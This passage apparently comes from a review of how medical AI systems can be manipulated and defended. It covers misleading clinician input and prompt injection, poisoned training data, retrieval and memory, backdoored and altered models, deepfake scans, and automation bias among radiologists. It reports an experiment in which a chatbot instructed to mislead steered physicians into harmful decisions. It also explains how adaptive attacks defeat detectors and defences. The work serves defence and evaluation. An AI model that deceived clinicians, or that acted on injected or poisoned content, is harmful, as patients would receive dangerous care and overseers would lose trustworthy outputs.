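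The misleading reasoning reduced the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants and largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models tested, had almost no drop. Good reasoning raised the share by an average of 20.4 points, partly because the models could copy the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list.

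Withholding clinicians' reasoning from the models would increase average accuracy only if more than about 79% of it were misleading, by the break-even calculation used earlier (20.4 / 25.8). A hospital that withheld it to prevent rare manipulation would therefore lose more accuracy than it gained. But this calculation leaves out the harmful recommendations in the misleading reasoning. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert reviewers had rated potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro, with its reasoning setting on high, repeated 11%.

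Lopez and colleagues simulated poor judgement, but someone who wanted a particular diagnosis could submit similar text on purpose. Their second experiment shows that a model that resists such text may also ignore an honest doctor's corrections. After each model's first answer, they argued either for the correct diagnosis or for a plausible wrong one. With more computing time to reason, GPT-5 kept 93.8% of its correct diagnoses, up from 54.3%, but corrected 26.3% of its wrong ones, down from 86.4%.

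### Poisoned training data and reference texts

Data poisoning affects the model before anyone uses it. Language models learn which words tend to follow others, so repeating a false statement about a drug in the training data makes a model more likely to include it in answers. A drug seller could attempt this without access to a hospital by publishing text that developers might later collect.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues corrupted training data on selected medical topics. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm from the model's output. Such a small share of a dataset can be a large share of the material on one topic. For example, 0.001% of a billion documents is 10,000. If 20,000 genuine documents discuss a particular disease, adding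 10,000 false ones would make a third of the material on that disease false.

Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the corruption. A change to one topic may barely affect an average score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, two of them about the disease. A model that got both wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points, which an evaluator would probably attribute to chance. Evaluators could detect the change by asking many questions about each topic that somebody might want to corrupt, but they would have to guess the topics.

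The number of false documents may matter more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models of several sizes trained on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. It found that 100 were not enough and that success depended on the number of poisoned documents, even though larger models trained on more data. If this held for medical misinformation, adding more training text would not weaken an attack.

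This might not hold for false medical facts, because the experiments tested backdoors, in which a trigger makes the model behave in an unwanted way. Many genuine documents mention a common disease and could counteract the false ones, but none contain a made-up trigger. Backdoors are also harder to find by testing, since a benchmark that never includes the trigger would show no loss of accuracy.

Someone can also alter a finished model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a version of the openly released model GPT-J that researchers edited to spread misinformation about chosen subjects. They published it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, to show that people might download it without knowing it had been altered. A hospital can reduce this risk by comparing the hash of a downloaded model with the one its original developer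 published, although this would not reveal poisoning in the developer's own training data.

Many systems also retrieve documents while answering, so a manipulator who can add to that collection can influence answers without waiting for a new model. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral students in medicine tried to find altered texts in a pool of 200. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of altered texts found with the share of flagged texts that were actually altered, was 0.49 when 20 were altered and 0.09 when two were. The students did better than if they had flagged every text, which would have scored 0.18 and 0.02, but not well enough to protect a reference library by reading it.

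Genuine entries can limit this kind of attack. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested software that stores past interactions and retrieves relevant ones later. With six genuine entries already in memory, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 6% of the time when the software retrieved three entries and 38% when it retrieved ten. The paper argues that a real hospital's millions of records would make success much less likely, but that depends on how many of them match the query. For a false entry about a rare disease, there may be few genuine records that match the same query, even in a large collection.

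### How well the defences work

Reminding a model to behave safely is the easiest defence. Clusmann and colleagues added a prompt requiring ethical behaviour, which reduced the success rate of injections on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other three models. Adding a second copy of the model as a supervisor did not significantly help either, perhaps because it processed the same image and shared the first copy's weaknesses.

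Defences were also unreliable in tests outside medicine. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that marking off data from instructions and repeating the user's task reduced attacks inconsistently and sometimes not at all. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), several defences even increased the success of injections. In the surgical study, when a false readout denied bleeding, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 50% to 37% but raised Qwen's from 42% to 67%. The study used only ten clips, so both changes may be partly due to chance.

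Separating data from instructions can work better if the system does more than insert markers and reminders. The defence in *The Model Knows Better* treats the question and answer options as trusted and the whole record as untrusted. On all five systems, attacks succeeded less often against it than against the other defences tested, and accuracy on unaltered questions changed by at most 0.4 points. The researchers were testing their own method against eight attacks, and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, might succeed more often.

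In *Will the User Ever Know?*, detectors that scan the input for injected commands substantially reduced attacks. But detectors also raise false alarms, and in *The Model Knows Better*, a flagged record receives no answer. If injections are uncommon, most of the records that an accurate detector blocks could be genuine, just as most positive results on an accurate test for a rare disease can be false. A saboteur could also insert an obvious command to make the system refuse a patient's case.

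Lopez and colleagues tested two other defences against misleading clinical opinions. One was a prompt stating that the clinician was unsure or inexperienced. The other was to run each case 20 times and keep only recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. The table shows the share of the clinician's harmful recommendations that the models repeated.

| Defence | Severity of harm | Without the defence | With the defence |
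|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about the clinician's uncertainty or inexperience | Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% |
| Prompts about the clinician's uncertainty or inexperience | Potentially fatal | 29.6% | 23.5% |
| Majority vote over 20 runs | Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Majority vote over 20 runs | Potentially fatal | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The prompts also recovered most or all of the diagnostic accuracy that the three models tested had lost to misleading reasoning, and the models still benefited from good reasoning. But the prompts were least effective in the most dangerous cases, and one of them made GPT-5 repeat potentially fatal steps more often.

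The vote worked better against those steps, but it also discarded about a fifth of the helpful ones. Voting depends on the harmful output being inconsistent across runs. If runs are independent, a manipulation that works 30% of the time will succeed in a majority of 20 runs less than 2% of the time, while one that works 70% of the time will do so about 95% of the time. Voting would have done little against Lee and colleagues' injections on GPT-5, which succeeded in every run.

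The Mount Sinai researchers recommend checking medical claims against external evidence before hospitals build models into clinical tools. This could catch the advice to treat bleeding with cold milk, if the evidence is sound and current. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) includes 600 outdated-guideline items for MedQA questions in its benchmark, because a superseded guideline can look as credible as a valid one.

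External medical evidence cannot show whether a particular patient had a blood clot. To check this, the software could retrieve the original scan report or laboratory result from the department that produced it, rather than rely on a letter that repeats it. Hospitals could also record who added each statement to a patient's file and when, so that a late or unsupported entry prompts a check before the model uses it.

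## Whether a supervising clinician notices the manipulation

When checks on files and records miss a manipulation, the last safeguard is usually a clinician who reviews the software's output before anyone acts on it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the hope that the human and the AI will detect each other's errors, but adds that recent studies question this.

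The review works only if the clinician sees the evidence independently of the software, can recognise the error, and is willing to overrule the output. The chance that it stops a manipulation is therefore

P(she sees the evidence) × P(she recognises the error, if she sees it) × P(she overrules, if she recognises it).

With invented values of 90%, 70% and 60%, the result is 38%. If a manipulation misleads the software in 90% of attempts, about 56% of attempts would then get past both the software and the clinician. That 56% is the figure that matters to patients, according to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's argument about joint performance.

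### Faint noise and false findings

Faint noise leaves the visible evidence in an image intact, and the subtle changes in the one-disease test of the chest X-ray diffusion study rarely altered a clinician's interpretation either. Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may easily catch such attacks because the software's wrong output does not match what the image shows. A radiologist who sees a healthy lung beside a report of a collapsed one will probably blame an ordinary software fault. Noticing the error is enough to protect the patient, although it does not expose the manipulator.

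This protection disappears if nobody reads the image, as in autonomous screening. It is also weak in borderline cases, such as the ambiguous moles that the dishonest dermatologist described by Finlayson and colleagues would choose, because a reviewer who is unsure of the diagnosis sees no clear mismatch between the image and the AI's output.

A generated tumour changes the scan itself, so a clinician can read the scan carefully, without knowing the software's answer, and still reach the diagnosis the manipulator wanted. To avoid the mistake, she would have to notice that the image is false.

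### Radiologists before and after a warning

The radiologists in the *CT-GAN* experiment did not know at first that the researchers had altered most of the scans. According to the paper's summary figures, the deception succeeded for 99.2% of inserted cancers and 95.8% of erased ones. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise where the researchers had removed a tumour. The radiologists thought a third of the inserted cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

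The researchers then explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to find the fakes in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for inserted cancers and 90% for erased ones. (The paper's introduction gives 60% and 87%.) An erased tumour may be harder to notice because the ordinary-looking tissue left behind gives a radiologist no reason to look closely. With three radiologists and 20 scans, these figures are rough, but the attack clearly still worked on radiologists who had been warned.

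In a larger study, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) showed 154 X-rays to 17 radiologists from six countries. Half of the images were entirely artificial, made by GPT-4o. The radiologists first rated image quality and gave diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose, and seven of them noticed that some images were artificial. After a warning, the radiologists distinguished real from artificial images with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 70% on a second set, which contained chest X-rays from a specialised generator.

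The warning's effect cannot be calculated from these results, because the first figure counts radiologists who noticed any fakes and the later ones count images. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that even the warned radiologists' individual accuracy at detecting the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92% and did not depend on years of experience. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* adds that their diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and artificial images. That would help someone making a fraudulent injury claim, who needs the radiologist to diagnose the fake fracture.

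Other studies found lower detection rates. In Wang and colleagues' reader study of artificial chest X-rays, the radiologists recognised 56% of the fakes made from a text description alone, but only 34% of those made by adding disease to a real person's normal X-ray. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of the synthetic MRI images as synthetic, but also 16.7% of the real ones, which is hardly better than guessing.

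False alarms limit how far a hospital can rely on its radiologists to spot fake X-rays. Radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays artificial. If 10 of 10,000 X-rays in a hospital were fakes of the harder kind, a radiologist performing at the same rates would catch three or four and wrongly suspect about 760 real ones. The rates might differ in practice, because 80% of the images in the study were artificial and the radiologists had been asked to look for fakes.

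Training does not reliably help either. Zhou and colleagues showed their five radiologists 100 real mammograms next to the altered versions, with the differences displayed. Two then became significantly worse at recognising real mammograms, and the other three did not change significantly.

### Following a wrong result

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table gives the mammography results, as reported in the review *Augmentation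 or erosion?*, and the results for aneurysm scans on which the AI raised a false alarm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Aneurysm scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

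The mammography columns compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from losing the correct advice. The aneurysm columns avoid this problem because they compare readings of the same scans with and without AI, but each percentage rests on only 30 readings. Experience helped in both experiments and in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, where misleading AI nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant breast cases, while advanced residents' accuracy held steady. But in the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was wrong.

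Doctors who know about AI can still be misled by it. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free ones. In a small mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, trying to change radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand made no significant difference to their decisions.

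Deference isn't always a failure of judgement, because accurate software is usually right when it disagrees with a doctor. Take the chemotherapy example again, with error rates of 1% for the software and 5% for the doctor, and assume that they never err on the same ordinary case. Suppose that somebody adds faint noise to 200 of 10,000 cases, which always misleads the software and never affects the doctor. The two would disagree in 778 cases:

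- 588 ordinary cases, in which the software is right 490 times and the doctor 98 times;
- 190 manipulated cases, in which the doctor is right every time.

The doctor would be right in 288 of the 778 disagreements, or 37%. If she could not tell the two groups apart, she would make fewer errors by always deferring to the AI, but all 200 manipulations would then succeed. Deferring because the AI is more accurate on average would therefore remove the protection a reviewing doctor is supposed to provide. A hospital can avoid having to choose between the doctor and the AI by settling disagreements with further evidence.

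### When the AI is the manipulator

A chatbot discusses the case with the doctor, so it can do more than display a wrong result. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested in a randomised experiment whether physicians would resist an AI that tried to mislead them. The 225 physicians, from 42 countries, all had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain and nerve conditions. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from that field.

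Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The researchers had instructed the model to steer physicians towards the correct options in the aligned condition and towards harmful ones in the adversarial condition. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful. The results cover 2,485 targeted decisions.

| Measure | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
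|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the rate of harmful choices rose by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). This rate alone understates the damage, because the remaining 26% of decisions with the adversarial AI were neither correct nor the harmful choice it promoted. Clinical experience did not clearly protect against the manipulation.

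Few physicians recognised the manipulation. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and the authority to make the final decision are not enough to make conversational AI safe.

The study is strong evidence about a compromised system, such as one whose model or operating instructions have been altered. An injected instruction could have a similar effect if the model adopted it as a goal. The study is only indirect evidence about a deceived system, such as a classifier that misreads an altered image, because that system has no instruction to persuade the doctor. Physicians might resist its errors more often, and the automation bias experiments are more direct evidence of how often.

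The figures also compare a harmful AI with a helpful one, so they do not show how the physicians would have done without AI. In a hospital, a nurse or colleague might question a harmful decision before anyone carried it out, but they would have to recognise an error that specialists in the experiment often missed.

### Which review arrangements help

A hospital can have clinicians read each case before they see the AI's output, it can order a second test, or it can give clinicians access to the original data. The table shows how much each would probably help. The entries are inferences from how the manipulations work, not results of trials.

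| Manipulation | Reading first | Second test | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise in a stored image | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Tumour added to a stored scan | Does not help | Helps | Helps |
| Tumour erased from a stored scan | Does not help | Helps if somebody orders it | Helps |
| Photograph of a different patient | Does not help | Helps | Does not help |
| False history from a patient | Does not help | Helps if a test can check the claim | Does not help |
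| Chatbot instructed to mislead | Probably helps | Helps | Helps if the clinician reads the data herself |

A clinician who reads the case before seeing the AI's output has her own opinion to compare with it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred to an AI noticeably more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammography experiment, but the participants and tasks also differed, so the order of reading may explain only part of the difference.

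The clinician should record her first reading before she sees the software's output. Otherwise, she may change her mind and leave no record of a disagreement that could have revealed a manipulation. The software should also produce its first answer without her opinion, because Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's misleading opinion can pull a language model towards the same mistake. The main drawback is that the software no longer saves the clinician time, since she has to read every case in full.

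A second test can settle a disagreement between the clinician's reading and the software's output, and it can also expose a false finding that appears in both. It must use evidence that the manipulator cannot reach. *CT-GAN* describes an authorised security test in which researchers covertly connected a device to a working hospital's CT scanner and altered its scans in transit. A repeat scan on that machine could have shown the same false tumour, but a biopsy or a scan at another hospital would not have. Because a biopsy carries risks, a repeat scan elsewhere may be the better first step.

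Doctors are much more likely to order a second test for an apparent tumour than for an apparently healthy lung. A person who erases a tumour is therefore less likely to be caught than one who adds one, unless the hospital also rechecks some normal results. Random rechecks are useful against widespread sabotage but offer little protection to an individual target. If 50 of 10,000 normal results had been altered, a random recheck of 200 would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If only one had been altered, the chance would be 2%.

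A hospital that has the scanner's original files could catch both added and erased tumours by using software to compare those files with the stored scans. Wang and colleagues found that comparison also helps radiologists who judge by eye. They showed each radiologist the harder fakes that he or she had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists then picked out the fake 79% to 84% of the time, depending on which model had made it. These rates overstate what they would achieve at work, because they knew that exactly one image in each pair was artificial.

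If the original file is missing, the patient's earlier scans are the next best comparison. A large tumour that appeared within weeks, or an old one that vanished without treatment, would need an explanation. For written records, the clinician should read the original laboratory result or scan report instead of relying on a chatbot's summary.

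## Measuring performance under deliberate manipulation

A hospital can test its software, file checks and reviewing clinicians together by asking a team to manipulate them under agreed rules. The test has six steps:

1. Name the decision that the diagnosis affects and who would gain from a wrong diagnosis.
2. Write the threat model, including how many attempts the manipulator gets.
3. Define which alterations are clinically plausible.
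4. Attack the whole workflow.
5. Score the results by clinical harm.
6. Have clinicians diagnose the same altered cases.

The threat model should assume a capable and well-informed manipulator. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tells researchers who test defences to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that artificial limits on the attacker's computing power are meaningless. A defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A limit on the number of attempts is more reasonable if the hospital can enforce it, for instance by locking an account after five rejected photographs.

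An alteration is clinically plausible if the manipulator could make it, the result would look like an ordinary case to the staff who handle it, and the patient's condition stays the same. Testers often let every pixel change by a small amount because this rule is easy to define, but it excludes plausible alterations such as photographing the same mole again from another angle. Clinicians should check a sample of the altered cases to see whether the apparent disease has changed. Such changes may have distorted the results of the diffusion study of chest X-rays.

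An attack on the whole workflow can be more or less effective than an attack on the model alone. Compression may destroy the faint noise an attacker has added before the image reaches the classifier, but an app that displays a risk score after every upload helps the attacker find an image that works.

Ranking systems by how many errors they make can be misleading because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that manipulation makes system A send 20 people with harmless moles for a biopsy and makes system B discharge five people with melanoma. System B makes fewer errors, but if a missed melanoma is 50 times as harmful as a needless biopsy, B's errors do 250 units of harm and A's do 20. Clinicians and patients should agree on these weights before anyone sees the results.

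### Robust error and attack success rate

Let *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) be the loss when the system gives the output *f*(*x*) to a patient whose true diagnosis is *y*. As before, *N*(*x*) contains the case *x* and every alteration of it that the threat model allows. The robust error is

E[ max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ], with the maximum taken over every *x*′ in *N*(*x*).

The formula gives the expected value, over cases, of the worst loss the manipulator could cause. If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a correct one, this value is the robust error. Robust accuracy, which is the same as counterfactual reliability, is one minus the robust error. If the loss measures harm, the formula gives the expected harm when the manipulator makes the most harmful permitted change to every case.

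Testers have to find the worst alteration separately for each case. If one attack misleads a classifier on 30 of 100 images and another misleads it on 30 different ones, accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but a manipulator who can choose between them for each image would reduce it to 40%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend running many attacks and scoring each image by the one that works best on it.

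The attack success rate is the number of successful manipulations divided by a denominator that varies between studies. The denominator may be all attempts, all cases, or only the cases that the system diagnosed correctly beforehand. In the study of hidden text and missed cancers, GPT-4o's rate was 67% or 86%, depending on the denominator.

A low attack success rate can also hide a poor system. The figures in this table are invented.

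| Result on 100 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without manipulation | 95 | 60 |
| Still correct under manipulation | 57 | 48 |
| Attack success rate, as a share of cases first diagnosed correctly | 40% | 20% |
| Robust accuracy | 57% | 48% |

System B has the lower attack success rate, but that rate leaves out the 40 cases system B got wrong without any manipulation. A hospital that expected manipulation would get more correct diagnoses from system A.

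Robust accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients are sick, a program that calls everyone healthy has a robust accuracy of 99% and an attack success rate of zero, because manipulating its input never changes its answer. Testers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity on both manipulated and unaltered cases.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate that looks harmless for one attempt may be serious if the manipulator can try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

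1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Repeated attempts on the same patient may not be independent. If a manipulation always works on 2% of patients and never on the others, 50 attempts on a randomly chosen patient have the same 2% chance of success as one attempt. Testing each patient once cannot show whether attempts are independent, so the test should include repeated attempts on the same patient. It should report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of patients with at least one success.

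Some systems give different answers to the same input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a randomised defence that misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. Anyone could defeat it by resubmitting the image until it made a mistake. At a 5% error rate, 14 submissions would give about an even chance of at least one misclassification.

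A test without any successful attempts can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose that a team makes 60 random attempts and all of them fail. The highest success rate *p* still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05,

which gives a *p* of about 5%. At that rate, a manipulator with 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

Even this bound applies only to attempts chosen in the same random way as the 60 in the test, so it does not cover a manipulator who searches for a change that works. In the earlier example of a simple classifier that adds up pixel values, the worst permitted change moved the total almost 400 times as far as a typical random one. Sixty thousand failed random attempts would reveal almost nothing about how that classifier responds to the worst change.

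### Attacks designed for the defence

Testers can rarely try every permitted alteration and may search poorly, so the robust error they measure is a lower bound on the true robust error. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that there is no way past a defence, because an attacker needs only one.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" shows how badly a test can underestimate vulnerability. It examines nine defences that the ICLR machine learning conference accepted in 2018, all of which supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on hiding the gradient that attacks such as PGD follow. Some rounded pixel values, so a tiny change had no effect unless it moved the pixel to the next level. Others resized the image at random, so the gradient kept changing. Standard attacks then failed, but images that could mislead the classifier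 still existed.

Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the rounding were absent, and averaged it over many random versions of the image. These and similar methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. One of the defences resized images at random, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible". Their own best attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and the new attack reduced that to zero. Athalye and colleagues could not undermine the claims for the other two defences, which both used forms of adversarial training.

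By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences with attacks they called adaptive, meaning designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 such defences they selected from leading conferences, using only known techniques. They found that designers often reused an attack that had beaten an older defence without adjusting it to the new one. The study dealt mainly with everyday photographs and handwritten digits, so its success rates do not carry over directly to medicine, but the same flaws in testing probably occur there too.

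Adaptive attacks have also defeated defences for language models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and that Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight they evaluated. Even an adaptive test may not find the worst case. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests a layered defence for systems that retrieve documents, states that its own adaptive attacker is minimal and that stronger ones exist.

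Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is too weak, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and a larger permitted change that causes no more errors. The last of these occurred in Gabriel and Yusuf's chest X-ray experiment. But the absence of these signs proves little, because, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they miss some defences that hide their gradients.

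### A detector for altered radiology images

A recent medical defence has not yet been tested against an adaptive attack. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) propose a way to detect faint noise that an attacker has added to X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Their program adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The random noise should barely change the output for a genuine image, but in an altered image it should disrupt the attacker's pattern and return the output to the true diagnosis. The program flags an image if the change exceeds a threshold, which they suggest setting at twice the standard deviation of the changes in genuine images.

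In one study, researchers tested a detector of altered images with three classifiers, three sets of images and four standard attacks. On average, the detector flagged 94.8% of altered images and 3.0% of genuine ones. These figures exclude attacks that failed to change the diagnosis and images that the classifier had misread before the attack. When the researchers counted all 624 chest X-rays in one test set, the detector caught 86.1% of the altered images for one classifier. Either way of counting may be reasonable. Missing a failed attack does little harm, but a hospital also needs to know how the detector performs on images the classifier misreads.

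The more serious problem is that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among their method's strengths but do not report trying to craft one. They argue that an attack that survives noise is difficult to make, but Athalye and colleagues had already made one in 2018 by averaging over the randomness.

Tramèr and colleagues also defeated a 2019 detector that used nearly the same idea. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of altered images, and it had appeared to withstand an attack that averaged over noise. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until the classifier's internal scores matched those of an ordinary image from another category. The detector then caught at most 17% of the altered images. When they also averaged over noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

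The radiology tests may also have been unusually easy for the detector. The attacks stopped as soon as the classifier's output changed, which probably left many images just on the wrong side of the cut-off. Tramèr and colleagues note that noise easily changes the classification of such images. An attacker who continued past that point might produce an image that the classifier still misdiagnoses after noise is added.

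This does not prove that the radiology detector would fail. The 2019 detector worked on small everyday photographs in ten categories, while the radiology classifiers make a yes-or-no judgement on medical images. However, a two-category classifier gives the attacker only one score to match, which could make the attack easier. A separate team that knows the detector's design should settle the question by attacking the classifier and detector together and reporting how many altered images change the diagnosis without being flagged. So far, the 94.8% detection rate has been shown only for attackers who do not know that the detector exists.

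### Mathematical guarantees

Certification proves that no permitted change to an image can alter the classifier's output. In the simple classifier mentioned above, no permitted change can move the total by more than 3,161. If an image's total is 4,000 above the cut-off, the tester can therefore certify it without searching for attacks.

The worst case for a deep network is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so certification methods calculate a cautious bound. They may fail to certify an image even when no attack could change its diagnosis. The share of images that are both certified and correctly diagnosed is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under a real attack is an upper bound. If a method certifies 40% of images as correct and the best attack leaves accuracy at 65%, robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%.

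Certifiable models often need special training that makes them less accurate on unaltered images, and some methods have to classify thousands of noisy copies of each image. The proof also covers only changes that fit its mathematical definition, so a limit on pixel changes does not cover a photograph of another patient or a false answer about bleeding. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues, which breaks certified defences with changes that exceed the certified limit but are still hard to see.

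A certificate of stability does not make a diagnosis correct, either. The program that calls everyone healthy would be very easy to certify.

### Red-teaming and automated audits

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately looking for ways to make it fail. For example, in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading questions would change a model's reading of a brain scan. They compared their own model, Neuro-VL, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

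The first test used 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal. A neutral question was a request to describe any abscess, for example, while a misleading one referred to "the abscess", sometimes with a location. The second test used 246 MRI scans that showed either a glioma (a kind of brain tumour) or an infarct (tissue killed by a loss of blood supply). Each question named either the correct diagnosis or the other one. The table shows how often each model avoided inventing a disease in the first test and identified the true type of lesion in the second.

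| Scan and question | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral question | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal scan, question assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal scan, question assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Scan with a lesion, question names the correct diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Scan with a lesion, question names the wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.4 did better than Neuro-VL when the question contained the right diagnosis and far worse when it contained the wrong one, so it was probably relying heavily on the question. A test with only helpful questions would have ranked GPT-5.4 above Neuro-VL. Misleading background information, such as symptoms that suggest another disease, reduced accuracy less than a misleading question did. Given such information, GPT-5.4 still identified the type of lesion in 70.3% to 86.2% of cases, compared with 86.6%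 to 95.9% for Neuro-VL.

These results do not measure robust accuracy, because Zhao and colleagues averaged over several wordings for each scan, whereas a manipulator would choose the wording that worked. They also did not revise the questions after seeing the answers. Neuro-VL had been trained to correct false assumptions in questions, so the test resembled its training. A language model scored the answers, and no clinicians received the same misleading questions. Zhao and colleagues are running a study of clinicians working with Neuro-VL.

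Other researchers want AI agents, programs that can write and run code on their own, to carry out security tests for hospitals that lack security specialists. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave each agent a trained prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four tests. Two measured how easily changes to the input altered the prediction. The third checked whether an outsider could tell whose records the model had learnt from, and the last measured how well the model's predicted probabilities matched real outcomes. The agent had to write the code, run the tests and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100.

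Three language models each attempted six versions of the task three times, for 54 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o succeeded in 11. GPT-4o usually failed because it stopped before submitting a report. The runs cost about $47 altogether, and Claude needed roughly 25 minutes to complete the six versions once.

The experiment tested whether agents can follow an audit plan, not whether they can discover a weakness. The instructions outlined every attack, the main attack took a single step, and success meant matching a reference calculation. Eniolade's prediction models were also much simpler than the deep networks that read medical images. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own attack. Newer agents might prove them wrong, but this experiment cannot show that because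 its agents carried out prescribed attacks.

Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. Two models earned a perfect mark for withstanding the one-step attack after training on similar attacks. Eniolade acknowledges that they may have been robust, or that the substitute model used to design the attack may have been too poor to find a harmful change. The combined score can also hide a failure. The one-step attack makes up 35% of it, so a model with no resistance to that attack and perfect marks elsewhere would score 65, enough for a "conditional" verdict instead of "not recommended". A hospital should therefore look at the result of each attack separately.

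### Testing after users have adapted

Robust error assumes that the manipulator wants to cause as much harm as possible. Patients who exaggerate usually want an appointment or a prescription, and they will stop if it takes too much effort. Hardt and colleagues therefore measure accuracy after people have responded to the classifier:

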